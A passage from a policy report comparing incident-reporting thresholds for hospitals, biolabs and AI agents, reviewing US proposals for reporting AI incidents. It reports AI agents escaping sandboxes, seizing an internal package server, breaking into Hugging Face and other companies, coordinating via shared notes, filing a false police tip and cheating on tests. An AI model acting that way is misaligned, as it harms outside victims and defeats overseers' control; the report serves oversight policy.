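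Hospitals were not more likely to capture the more serious group of events in either study. A reporting duty limited to severe cases may therefore fail to catch even those cases.

Hospitals relied on these internal systems to meet their duty to report events externally. Reviewers judged that 15 of the 94 captured events met the reporting requirements of a state or of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals had reported five. States should have received eight reports but received one. One of the missing reports concerned a patient who died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. The sample is small, but an earlier HHS OIG study similarly found that hospitals had reported 3 of 35 qualifying harm events to states.

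HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm and recommends that AHRQ and CMS align the definitions in use. Both agencies agreed, as they had in 2012 when HHS OIG asked them to draw up a list of potentially reportable events for hospitals to use.

### Two new definitions of infection

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the national system through which hospitals report infections that patients acquire during their care. It changed the definitions of two important categories, in 2013 and 2015. One change replaced what hospitals counted, and the other narrowed it, which is much easier to adjust for.

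#### Ventilators

Until 2013, hospitals reported pneumonia in patients on ventilators. They counted a case when a patient had new or worsening shadows on a chest X-ray along with signs such as fever and an abnormal white-cell count. Doctors often read the same X-ray differently, and many other conditions produce similar shadows, so two hospitals with identical patients could report different rates.

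For adults, the CDC replaced this with "ventilator-associated events", which are identified first from the ventilator's settings. The basic event occurs when a patient has been stable or improving for at least two days and then needs a specified increase in oxygen or air pressure that lasts at least two more days. The next tier also requires signs of infection and a new course of antibiotics, and the one after that adds laboratory evidence of pneumonia. Staff can read the settings from a record, and software can find the events automatically.

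The new definition is objective, but the basic event it counts is not pneumonia. Fluid on the lungs can meet the definition, while a mild pneumonia may not. Removing a class of cases from the old rate therefore doesn't produce the new one, as it would if the definition had only become narrower. A fair comparison requires someone to apply both definitions to the same patients' records. Similarly, a monitor that looked for unusual network traffic instead of "misaligned behaviour" would give more consistent counts of something less close to what people care about.

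#### Urinary catheters

The other change concerned urinary infections in patients with a catheter, a tube that drains the bladder. In January 2015 the CDC stopped counting infections caused by yeast, which is often harmless in these patients' urine, and raised the threshold for bacteria in a urine sample to 100,000 colony-forming units per millilitre. Lower counts could previously qualify. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, a set of expert recommendations, says the aim was to match what doctors regard as a real infection with symptoms.

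The change removed many cases. According to a study of an Indian hospital, published in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control* (2019), the yeast *Candida* accounted for 26.1 per cent of these infections in American data from 2013. Excluding yeast alone could therefore have cut the recorded rate by about a quarter without any improvement in patient care.

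Suppose a hospital recorded 20 infections in 2014, five of them from yeast, and 12 in 2015. The published count fell by 40 per cent. Under the new definition, which excludes yeast, the 2014 figure would have been 15, so the real improvement was 20 per cent.

*Dropping the urine culture*, a study of a hospital's efforts to reduce these infections, made this kind of correction by recounting its 2014 cases under the 2015 definition. The Indian researchers instead compared the two sets of criteria in their intensive care patients. Both methods need the original laboratory results, because no one can tell from a record of "infection" alone whether the case would still qualify.

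Another check is to follow a measure that the definition cannot affect. *Catheter-associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs) and non-CAUTI hospital-onset urinary tract infections* cites research on positive urine cultures, which are samples that grew microbes in the laboratory. When the CDC revised its definition in 2009 and again in 2015, the rate of reported infections fell, but the rate of positive cultures did not seem to change. The paper concludes that the new definitions appear to be mainly responsible for the fall.

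Narrowing one category can also enlarge another. The same paper notes that the urinary change can increase the number of reportable bloodstream infections from central lines. Under the CDC's rules, a bloodstream infection is attributed to the central line only if it did not start elsewhere in the body. Once yeast in the urine stopped counting as an infection, it could no longer explain yeast in the blood, which could then be attributed to the central line.

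### Penalties and gaming

Medicare has given hospitals a financial reason to care about these definitions. Under a policy that began in fiscal 2009, it does not pay extra to treat certain conditions that patients develop in hospital. Since fiscal 2015, it has also ranked hospitals on measures that include infection rates and cut inpatient payments by 1 per cent for the worst-performing quarter. Because the ranking is relative, some hospitals lose money even if all of them improve. A hospital that looks harder for infections than others do may find more of them and fall into the worst-performing quarter as a result.

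These policies apply to very little of the harm patients suffer. Of the events HHS OIG's doctors found in 2018, 5 per cent were on the ranking programme's list and 2 per cent were on the older policy's list.

Hospital-acquired conditions fell by 17 per cent between 2010 and 2014 and another 13 per cent between 2014 and 2017, according to AHRQ. CMS has said its payment policies and other initiatives reduced them. But infections from central lines were already falling before the ranking programme began, and the CDC narrowed its definition of urinary infections within months of the programme's start. Anyone who compared raw counts of urinary infections before and after the penalties could have credited the penalties with a fall that came from the new definition.

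*Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* avoids this problem. The researchers examined the ranking programme together with a second one that raises or lowers payments according to performance. They applied the 2015 bacterial threshold for urinary infections to earlier years as well. For catheter and central-line infections, they used data only from adult intensive care units that had been reporting for years, because other units had to start reporting in January 2015. They compared trends before and after the programmes took effect and found no association with lower infection rates, either in hospitals that treat many poorer patients or in others.

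This result disappoints supporters of penalties, but it is also modest evidence against large-scale gaming. If hospitals had responded to the penalties by relabelling many infections, recorded rates should have fallen faster than before. Hospitals could still have started relabelling earlier, when reporting became mandatory, or relabelled too few infections to affect the trend.

There are grounds to suspect gaming in individual cases. In 2017, HHS OIG urged CMS to use additional tools to identify gaming and raised concerns about how hospitals might be departing from federal definitions. The timing rule gives hospitals an opportunity, because an infection already present on admission does not count against them. In the 2025 study, one hospital did not report a gut infection because staff considered it present on admission, although it had developed more than three days after the patient was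 admitted.

Hospitals in that study failed to report five of the nine infections that CMS required them to report. When HHS OIG asked why, the hospitals either wrongly believed the infections did not meet the criteria or could not establish whether anyone had reported them. Either confusion or gaming could explain both answers. The study could not distinguish between them because it checked only for missing reports, and staff who were merely confused would probably also have reported some infections that did not qualify.

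Hospitals can also lower their recorded infection rates by testing less, which need not be dishonest. *Diagnostic stewardship to improve patient outcomes and healthcare-associated infection (HAI) metrics* describes a programme that halved inappropriate orders for urine cultures and cut diagnoses of catheter infections by 33 per cent. Many catheterised patients have harmless bacteria in their urine, so fewer tests can spare them a wrong diagnosis and needless antibiotics. But a hospital's rate would also fall if it stopped testing patients who were really ill. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need an outcome that is harder for hospitals to avoid recording, such as the number of patients whose urinary infections later spread to the blood.

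## Biological laboratories: releases outside the primary barrier

Hospital reporting depends heavily on what people count as harm. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, by contrast, must notify the government at once if a pathogen gets past a defined barrier, even if nobody falls ill. "Containment" has a legal meaning in this field, so its rules are probably the closest existing model for a reporting threshold based on what an AI agent reached.

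### Primary and secondary barriers

Laboratories use layers of barriers to contain pathogens. The primary barrier is the one closest to the material, often a biological safety cabinet, which is a ventilated enclosure where a worker handles cultures. A sealed centrifuge rotor is also a primary barrier, because it holds in the fluid if a tube breaks while spinning.

The secondary barrier is the room and its air handling. At biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels, people enter through two sets of doors and the windows stay shut. The ventilation draws air in from the surrounding areas, so anything released in the room tends to stay there. The primary barrier still contains the pathogen if a worker drops a flask inside the cabinet, but not if the flask breaks on the floor, where the room may still protect everyone else in the building.

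The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets out these layers in its guidelines for work with genetically engineered material. Under the guidelines, primary containment includes laboratory practices as well as equipment. At level 3, for instance, staff may not work with open vessels on an open bench. A worker who did so would breach primary containment even if all the equipment was working.

### The select agent rule

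American law calls pathogens that could severely threaten public health or agriculture "select agents", a term unrelated to AI agents. They include Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the same rules cover toxins such as ricin. Laboratories that keep any of these must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

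The reporting rule is section 73.19 of title 42 of the federal regulations, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*. A laboratory must immediately notify the CDC or APHIS when it discovers either of these:

- a release that causes an occupational exposure, for example through a worker's skin, eyes or lungs
- a release "outside of the primary barriers of the biocontainment area"

Neither requires anyone to fall ill or the pathogen to leave the room. The laboratory can first give notice by phone or email, with the name of the pathogen, an estimate of the quantity, the time and place, the number of people potentially exposed and the laboratory's response. A written form must follow within seven days. Laboratories must also report a theft or loss even if they have since recovered the material.

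The matching rule for animal diseases, in LegalFix's *Section 121.19*, has the same two triggers. The rule for plant diseases, on FindLaw, covers only releases outside the primary barriers, presumably because plant diseases rarely infect workers.

The exposure trigger still requires some judgement, because the regulation defines occupational exposure as contact that is "reasonably anticipated". The barrier trigger is usually easier to apply, because staff can often see which side of the barrier a spill is on.

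### How the line moves with the hazard

The NIH guidelines cover a much wider range of research and set stricter reporting requirements for more dangerous work. At level 2, laboratories must immediately report spills and accidents that result in an overt exposure. Virginia Tech (2019) gives a needle stick and a splash as examples. At level 3, they must also report potential exposures, such as when a tube breaks on the floor while everyone in the room is wearing a respirator and nobody can tell whether anyone breathed in the contents. For a few especially dangerous influenza viruses, including the 1918 strain, laboratories must report every spill and accident, "even if relatively minor".

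NIH plans to replace these guidelines. It published a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) and took comments until 19 October. The current guidelines apply until NIH completes the new policy, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

| Biosafety level | Current guidelines: report immediately | Draft policy: report within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overt exposures | Exposures that need treatment specific to the pathogen, beyond first aid |
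| 3 and 4 | Overt or potential exposures | Any incident |

At any level, the draft also requires reports of possible laboratory-acquired infections, releases that could put the community at risk, and compliance violations such as working without approval.

The draft would widen the gap between the levels' reporting requirements. At levels 3 and 4, a laboratory would have to report an equipment failure that might have led to a release, even if the backup worked. For example, it would have to tell NIH if an exhaust fan stopped and a second fan took over. A level 2 laboratory would report a needle stick to its institution's own biosafety committee if the injury needed only first aid. Minor spills of low-risk material would generally need no report if nothing breached containment and staff cleaned up properly.

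A drawback of the treatment test at level 2 is that two workers could have identical needle sticks, and only the injury for which a doctor prescribed a drug would clearly meet the test. An exposure to a pathogen with no specific treatment might not meet it at all, though the laboratory might still have to report a potential infection.

Under the draft, institutions would also have to post all their incident reports online, including those that do not go to NIH. The public can currently use a freedom of information request to get reports that were sent to NIH, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the two sets of rules. Institutions could report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement unless the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment. Protection would therefore depend partly on luck, unlike in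 aviation's voluntary programmes, where it depends on people's conduct.

### What the release figures measure

The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, the year covered by its latest annual report. None of the releases led to illness, death or transmission. The table adds the figures for three earlier years.

| Year | Reports of releases | Reports that led to illness |
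|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 193 | 0 |
| 2020 | 158 | 1 |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 |

The 2018 figures come from a report to Congress quoted by Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, and the 2020 figures come from a later report by the Federal Select Agent Program (2022). Over the four years, 2 of the 839 reported incidents led to illness. If the rules had required laboratories to report only illnesses, the other 837 incidents would have been missed.

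The Federal Select Agent Program describes the number of incidents in the 2024 figures as small and says none posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. That is a fair description of the outcomes, but the lack of illness does not show that the barriers worked well. Some exposed workers may have stayed healthy because they were treated early, which is one reason to report an exposure before symptoms appear.

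The total is also a poor measure of how often high-security laboratories leak. In 2018, 127 of the 193 reports came from organisations not registered with the programme, typically places that find a select agent in a sample sent for diagnosis. For example, a hospital technician might open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn days later that it contained a select agent. If registered laboratories made the same share of reports in 2024 as in 2018, they made about 93 of the 273.

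The programme's early years give some idea of what a harm-based system would find. Between 2003 and 2006 it received 46 reports of possible releases, according to a report to Congress published by the CDC. Five were confirmed as releases, all discovered through illness. The yearly number of reports has since grown more than twentyfold, perhaps largely because laboratories recognise and report more releases.

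### The anthrax samples of 2014

In June 2014, CDC staff spent about a week unaware that they might have had a release. According to the CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, on 5 June a scientist in a level 3 laboratory in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight kinds of dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, for analysis by a machine that identifies bacteria quickly. Staff believed the treated samples were dead and used them in three laboratories that were not equipped for live anthrax.

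On 13 June a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate used to check that the anthrax sample was sterile. The material on the plate had been treated for only 10 minutes, while the samples that left the laboratory had been treated for 24 hours. The growth therefore did not prove that those samples contained live bacteria, but the CDC told Congress that it could not rule out a risk to the staff who received them.

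The CDC announced that as many as 75 staff might have been exposed to anthrax and offered them treatment (PBS, *As many as 75 scientists exposed to anthrax bacteria, CDC says*, 2014). It also reported the incident to the Federal Select Agent Program (CIDRAP, *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*). Its review later concluded that exposure to live anthrax was "not impossible" but extremely unlikely (ISHN, *CDC Director releases after-action report on recent anthrax incident*).

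In little more than a month, the assessment changed from a routine transfer to a possible mass exposure, and then to a probable false alarm. A rule based on harm would never have required a report, but the event exposed a serious weakness because the laboratory had not used a validated method of killing the bacteria. If it had made the same mistake with a shorter treatment, it could have sent live anthrax to people who thought it was harmless.

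In Atlanta, people carried the samples out because they were wrong about what the samples contained, and nothing broke through a barrier. Anthropic and Irregular made a similar mistake when they thought their test environments were offline.

Current select agent rules address this kind of mistake. A laboratory that treats a pathogen to make it harmless can normally stop handling it as a select agent only after tests confirm that the method works. An AI developer following the same approach would test a sandbox for open connections before each risky run and treat an untested sandbox as connected to the internet.

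### How far the comparison holds

Because a pathogen doesn't choose to cross a barrier, a release points to a fault in equipment, training or procedure, and repairing that fault usually solves the problem. An AI agent that crosses a boundary may also have been looking for a way out. The laboratory rule, like most definitions in computer security, includes no test for that behavior.

That is a real gap, but it also makes the rule quick to apply. A laboratory has to report where the pathogen went even if it does not yet know why. Under the NIH draft, the institution notifies NIH within 24 hours and sends a full report within 30 days. The draft form for that report has a section on root causes (NIH, 2026). An AI developer could likewise report what its agent had reached and explain the cause later.

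The difference in motive also affects how much protection a second barrier gives. If two barriers each fail on one day in a hundred and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. It is reasonable to assume that failures of a cabinet and a ventilation system are unrelated, because a pathogen that gets out of the cabinet does not look for a weakness in the ventilation. An agent that gets past one barrier might look for a weakness in the next, as OpenAI's agents did once they had control of the package server. The NIH draft's requirement to report the failure of one layer when the backup holds therefore makes even more sense for AI agents than for pathogens.

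NIH already treats working practices as part of containment, which weakens the other main objection, that a laboratory barrier is a physical object while an agent's boundary may exist only as a sentence in a prompt. The draft incident form has a box for failure to follow the containment conditions that the biosafety committee approved. Breaking a written condition can therefore be a reportable incident, provided the committee set that condition before the work began. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents set no such condition on which systems the models could attack.

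Even a technical boundary can be hard to place. If OpenAI's sandboxes were the primary barrier and its internal network was the room, then on 27 June staff saw agents in the room, outside the barrier. Under a rule like the one for select agents, OpenAI would have had to notify a regulator that day, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deliberately let agents use the package server, and had never needed to decide whether that server was inside the primary barrier. Whether the notes agents left there in May were outside the barrier would depend on that decision.

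The rule fits the AISI tests least well, because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. The NIH draft covers laboratory research and excludes deliberate releases of organisms, such as field trials. Running a hacking agent on the open internet is closer to a field trial than to a laboratory experiment with a leak. Such a test needs its own conditions, agreed beforehand, on what the agent may do to the people and systems it encounters.

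Such a strict rule would be hard to apply widely because of the number of reports it would produce. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and received fewer than 300 release reports, few enough for officials to look at each one. A regulator that asked for a report whenever an AI agent left its sandbox, however harmless the task, probably could not review them all. It would do better to copy the grading by hazard, with the strictest rule for work such as hacking tests that run without the usual filters.

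Developers would also need a legal duty to report. NIH can impose its rules because institutions accept them as a condition of funding, and privately funded research is generally outside federal biosafety policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. A statute requires registration with the Federal Select Agent Program, so that requirement applies to private companies too. Most frontier AI developers are private companies that do not depend on research grants, so only a similar statute would reliably cover them.

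## Proposed reporting lines for AI agents

Since OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, members of Congress, the White House, outside researchers and OpenAI itself have called for developers to report or investigate more incidents. They broadly agree that incidents during testing should count, because the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins began there. They disagree about whether failed attempts should count and whether an incident must put someone outside the company at risk.

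### Wider legal duties

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill's text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the same four categories of critical safety incident as California's SB 53, but two of them no longer require death or injury:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft
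- loss of control of a frontier model

The other two categories, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, keep California's conditions almost unchanged.

The reporting duty would apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. The company would have to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Reports would be confidential, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Each report would state whether the incident involved internal use. Deception is the only incident category that excludes any kind of test. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million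 for each day of delay.

The bill does not define "loss of control", and a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) only repeats the phrase. Officials could read it to mean that an agent got past the limits its developer had set. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days after staff found that someone or something had taken over the package server. A company's lawyers would probably say that a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop a model. OpenAI could then argue that it never lost control, because staff shut down the runs on 19 July. The section on rule-making does not include this definition among the subjects it leaves to the Under Secretary.

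The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Senator Mark Warner has a separate bill on tracking AI security and safety incidents, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026).

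In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the House bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could submit confidential reports of incidents, but the Under Secretary would not have to review their reports, only those from developers.

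OpenAI made a narrower request on 21 August, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. They would presumably still send reports to Cal OES within 15 days.

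This wording describes the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it leaves out most of what OpenAI's agents did in the two months before. Separately from the reporting trigger, OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models that get round a developer's internal controls. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the law, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. California's legislative session was nearly over by then, and in November the Governor was still only recommending that the state expand incident reporting.

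The broadest of the legal proposals is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, which the research organisation GovAI published on 18 September. It recommends extending mandatory reporting in American states and the EU to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. None of its seven recommendations includes a new recipient or deadline, so reports would presumably go to the existing authorities on their current timetables.

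GovAI is more specific about what should follow a report. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and show that they had made them, and the lessons would be shared with other companies. GovAI points out that the EU does not currently require an outside investigation, even when a developer notifies it, as OpenAI did.

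GovAI also recommends trying safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Aviation's voluntary programmes do this for pilots and controllers, with exceptions for serious misconduct. An AI version would need similar exceptions, or a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it first.

### METR's logs and investigations

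METR's proposal covers what companies should record and investigate, and does not depend on a regulator. In a 28 July post, METR outlined how outside researchers could study an agent's behaviour after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that, under the proposal, companies would log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

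An investigation would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents. It would then look for causes, such as a training run that had rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fixes addressed them. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggests removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes, for the most thorough investigations. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

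The Hugging Face investigation did not meet this standard. The investigators had little chance of finding out why the agents acted as they did, because they could not run the main research model and, according to METR (2026), the earlier incidents from training were out of scope.

METR had already compiled a log of its own. It collected most of its 44 incidents for the Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of AI agents inside major developers that it carried out in February and March 2026. They came from three sources:

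- **METR's own tests (18 incidents).** METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.
- **Public documents (24).** An AI agent searched for incidents described in enough detail. It found 21 in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and three in an OpenAI blog post.
- **Companies in the assessment (2).** They shared these anonymously.

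METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It graded each incident by the level of oversight needed to catch or stop it, and a Claude model assigned the finer scores.

The total of 44 therefore does not show how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more detail than its competitors. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That conclusion offers limited reassurance, because the catalogue could include only incidents that somebody had already caught.

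### The White House demand and the federal practices

On 9 October, after Anthropic told the government about its agents' visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They called this duty "not optional" and applied it to all companies, according to the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. Two months earlier, the White House had presented companies with a framework that had no process for public incident reporting, according to *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026).

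The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cites no statute. It also does not define an incident or specify what would happen to a company that did not report one. A cautious company might report every odd action by an agent, while another might report only break-ins, and both could claim to have complied.

A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition that could fill part of this gap. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" (SI), the administration's term for advanced AI. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep it under human oversight. The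 definition applies whether or not the incident affects an outsider. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The word "implicitly" would cover the AISI test in which an agent invented people on GitHub, even though nobody had told it not to. The agencies' examples also include exploiting a misconfiguration, contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised payments. They distinguish a control incident, whose source is the AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a computer system or its data. Their definition therefore centres on the agent's behaviour, unlike ordinary security definitions.

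The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Some practices may apply only to more severe incidents, but the agencies leave severity scores for future work, so a developer that follows the guidance today has to set its own thresholds. The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Because the guidance is voluntary, an affected company cannot use it to demand notification.

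The task force has since begun work on a more permanent system. At a meeting on 15 October, it adopted its charter, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

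Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Task force members also discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent, reports that the task force advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. Constantin mentions legal protection only for infrastructure operators, so Emergent's broader claim needs better evidence.

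The table compares the proposals on the same four points.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How fast | Testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control, access to weights, catastrophic harm, some deception | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | Both |
| OpenAI's request | Conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose its confidential information | Presumably Cal OES | Presumably 15 days | Training and evaluation |
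| GovAI | Incidents and near misses | Presumably existing authorities | Presumably existing deadlines | Both |
| METR | Conduct clearly against people's intentions | The company's log, then independent investigators for the worst cases | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Both |
| White House demand | "Incidents", undefined | Government, affected parties and the public | Immediately | No exclusion |
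| NIST, NSA and CISA | Significant uninstructed actions, depending on severity | Affected parties, government and the public | No binding deadline | Both |

### Three events as a test

Three simplified cases based on events in 2026 show how much the choice matters. In the first, an agent with no internet access asks an internal server to fetch a web page, and the server refuses. In the second, agents take administrator control of that server, but staff stop them before they reach anyone else. In the third, someone mistakenly leaves a connection open, and an agent in a hacking test uses it to enter a real company's customer database.

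| Proposal | Failed attempt | Internal compromise | Open connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Only if it counts as loss of control | Only if it counts as loss of control |
| OpenAI's request | No | Probably not | Yes |
| GovAI | If it counts as a near miss | Yes, at least as a near miss | Yes |
| METR | Logged if clearly deliberate | Logged, perhaps investigated | Logged, probably investigated |
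| White House demand | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Near miss at most | Control incident | Control incident |

The FRONTIER Act is least clear about the two more serious events, although its trigger looks strict. A one-sentence definition of loss of control would make clear whether each is covered. The failed attempt is difficult to classify under the GovAI and agency proposals because they require a judgment about how close it came to succeeding. A server's refusal might count as a near miss if the server had a known flaw, but hardly if the server was secure and the refusal was isolated.

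The results change if the agent in the third event uses the open connection to send a false tip to the police, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The agent has not bypassed the police's security or exposed confidential information, so OpenAI's wording would not cover the tip. Submitting a web form would also be hard to call a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. The agencies' definition would still apply if the tip counted as "significant".

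### The main disagreements

#### Attempts or only successes

A blocked attempt lets a developer see what an agent would do if the barrier failed, before anyone has been hurt. Other copies of the same model may still be trying to get past the barrier, as they were after the failed request at OpenAI on 8 May.

The practical objection is the number of reports, because models learn partly by trying things that do not work. METR found about 100 cheating solutions in its own tests alone and thinks there were probably more attempts that failed.

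This objection is much weaker against reporting totals. A developer could submit a separate report for each attempt that got past at least one barrier, and a periodic count of the rest with a few examples. Developers would still need a consistent way to count attempts, which none of the proposals provides.

#### Whether an outsider must be affected

OpenAI's request would limit reports to events that put an outsider's confidential information at risk. One advantage is that reports would cover events the affected company has an obvious claim to know about and leave out those that mostly hurt the developer, such as an agent crashing its developer's own server. Another is that developers would not have to report internal weaknesses, which could help a thief if the report leaked before the developer fixed the flaw.

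But a developer may learn about the outsiders last, as OpenAI did in July. An AI company's internal systems may also hold the weights of models that could do great damage if misused. The FRONTIER Act treats access to weights as reportable in itself.

The word "could" in OpenAI's wording might reduce the difference. An agent that has strong hacking skills and controls an internet-connected server could plausibly attack an outsider next, so an official might ask for a report at that point. A developer would probably read the wording more narrowly. The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel addresses the worry about leaks better than excluding internal compromises does.

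#### Evidence of a model's intent

METR's catalogue includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. This restriction makes sense for people concerned about misalignment, because other developers' models may have learned the same behavior. Those developers can learn less from an agent that merely followed a badly written instruction, so limited investigative time is better spent on deliberate misconduct.

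However, intent is a poor condition for reporting. The developer holds nearly all the evidence and may need weeks to interpret it, as Anthropic did, but the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours.

NIST, NSA and CISA avoid much of this difficulty by asking whether the action was "uninstructed", meaning neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Staff can usually check this by reading the prompts and other inputs. The rule still has awkward results. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them into a hospital's network, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not regard it as the main cause of a control incident, although the hospital would suffer the same break-in either way. In another hard case, Anthropic's tester told Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company, and it attacked a real one with nearly the same name. A developer might argue that the attack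 was instructed and only the target was wrong.

Asking about an agent's intent is more useful after a report has arrived. METR's questions about motives can then help determine which cases deserve months of work and what the developer should change.

#### Systems made of many agents

OpenAI's message board became dangerous because many agents could read the notes and build on one another's work. The definition used by NIST, NSA and CISA covers "one or more" agents, and the agencies advise developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels. The FRONTIER Act refers only to a frontier model. That wording could still cover hundreds of agents running on the same model, but the bill has no test for when their separate actions count as one incident.

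Responsibility for reporting is harder to assign when a system combines models from several developers. Suppose a bank runs a team of agents on models from three companies, and together they send customers' records to an outside service. Only the bank, as the operator, can see the whole exchange, which is the best argument for making operators report. The argument for keeping the duty on developers is that they understand their models better and can repair them, while many operators could not tell which agent caused the problem. If all four companies had to report, a regulator could easily count one event four times.

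GovAI has called for more reliable attribution. If investigators could trace an agent's actions to the company running it, they could merge duplicate reports, and victims such as Hugging Face would know whom to ask for help.

#### Models outside the largest laboratories

The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties, such as annual audits, apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes a supporter who says tying coverage to large investments spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". That is a fair reason to limit audits. The incident duty has no minimum for revenue or spending, but it depends on the computing threshold, which would exempt most small developers.

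The case for a computing-power threshold is strongest if the models that need the most computing power are also the most dangerous. That is broadly plausible, but Anthropic told California's legislature that one of the models involved in its own break-ins was below SB 53's threshold, which is the same as the bill's. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the bill would cover fewer of the dangerous ones.

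A reporting duty on developers also depends on what others tell them. AISI, not Anthropic, discovered the GitHub incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's 72 hours to report would have started only once it had learned enough from AISI to believe that a reportable incident had occurred.

NIST, NSA and CISA address their practices mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A small company might reasonably struggle to follow all ten practices. But telling another company that an agent has entered its systems takes little more than an email, and the affected company needs to know regardless of the developer's size.

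## How the definition changes counts and incentives

Each proposed reporting threshold would produce a different number of reports from the same year of incidents. Regulators and customers judge a developer partly by its total, so the definition can also influence how hard the developer looks for incidents and how it classifies them.

### Nine events under five definitions

The table below applies five definitions to eight events from 2026 and one invented case. In the invented case, a shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent's login lets it change the whole database, nobody has told it to leave anything alone, and it deletes a year of orders by mistake.

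The definitions are:

- physical harm: a death or bodily injury, as in California's loss-of-control category
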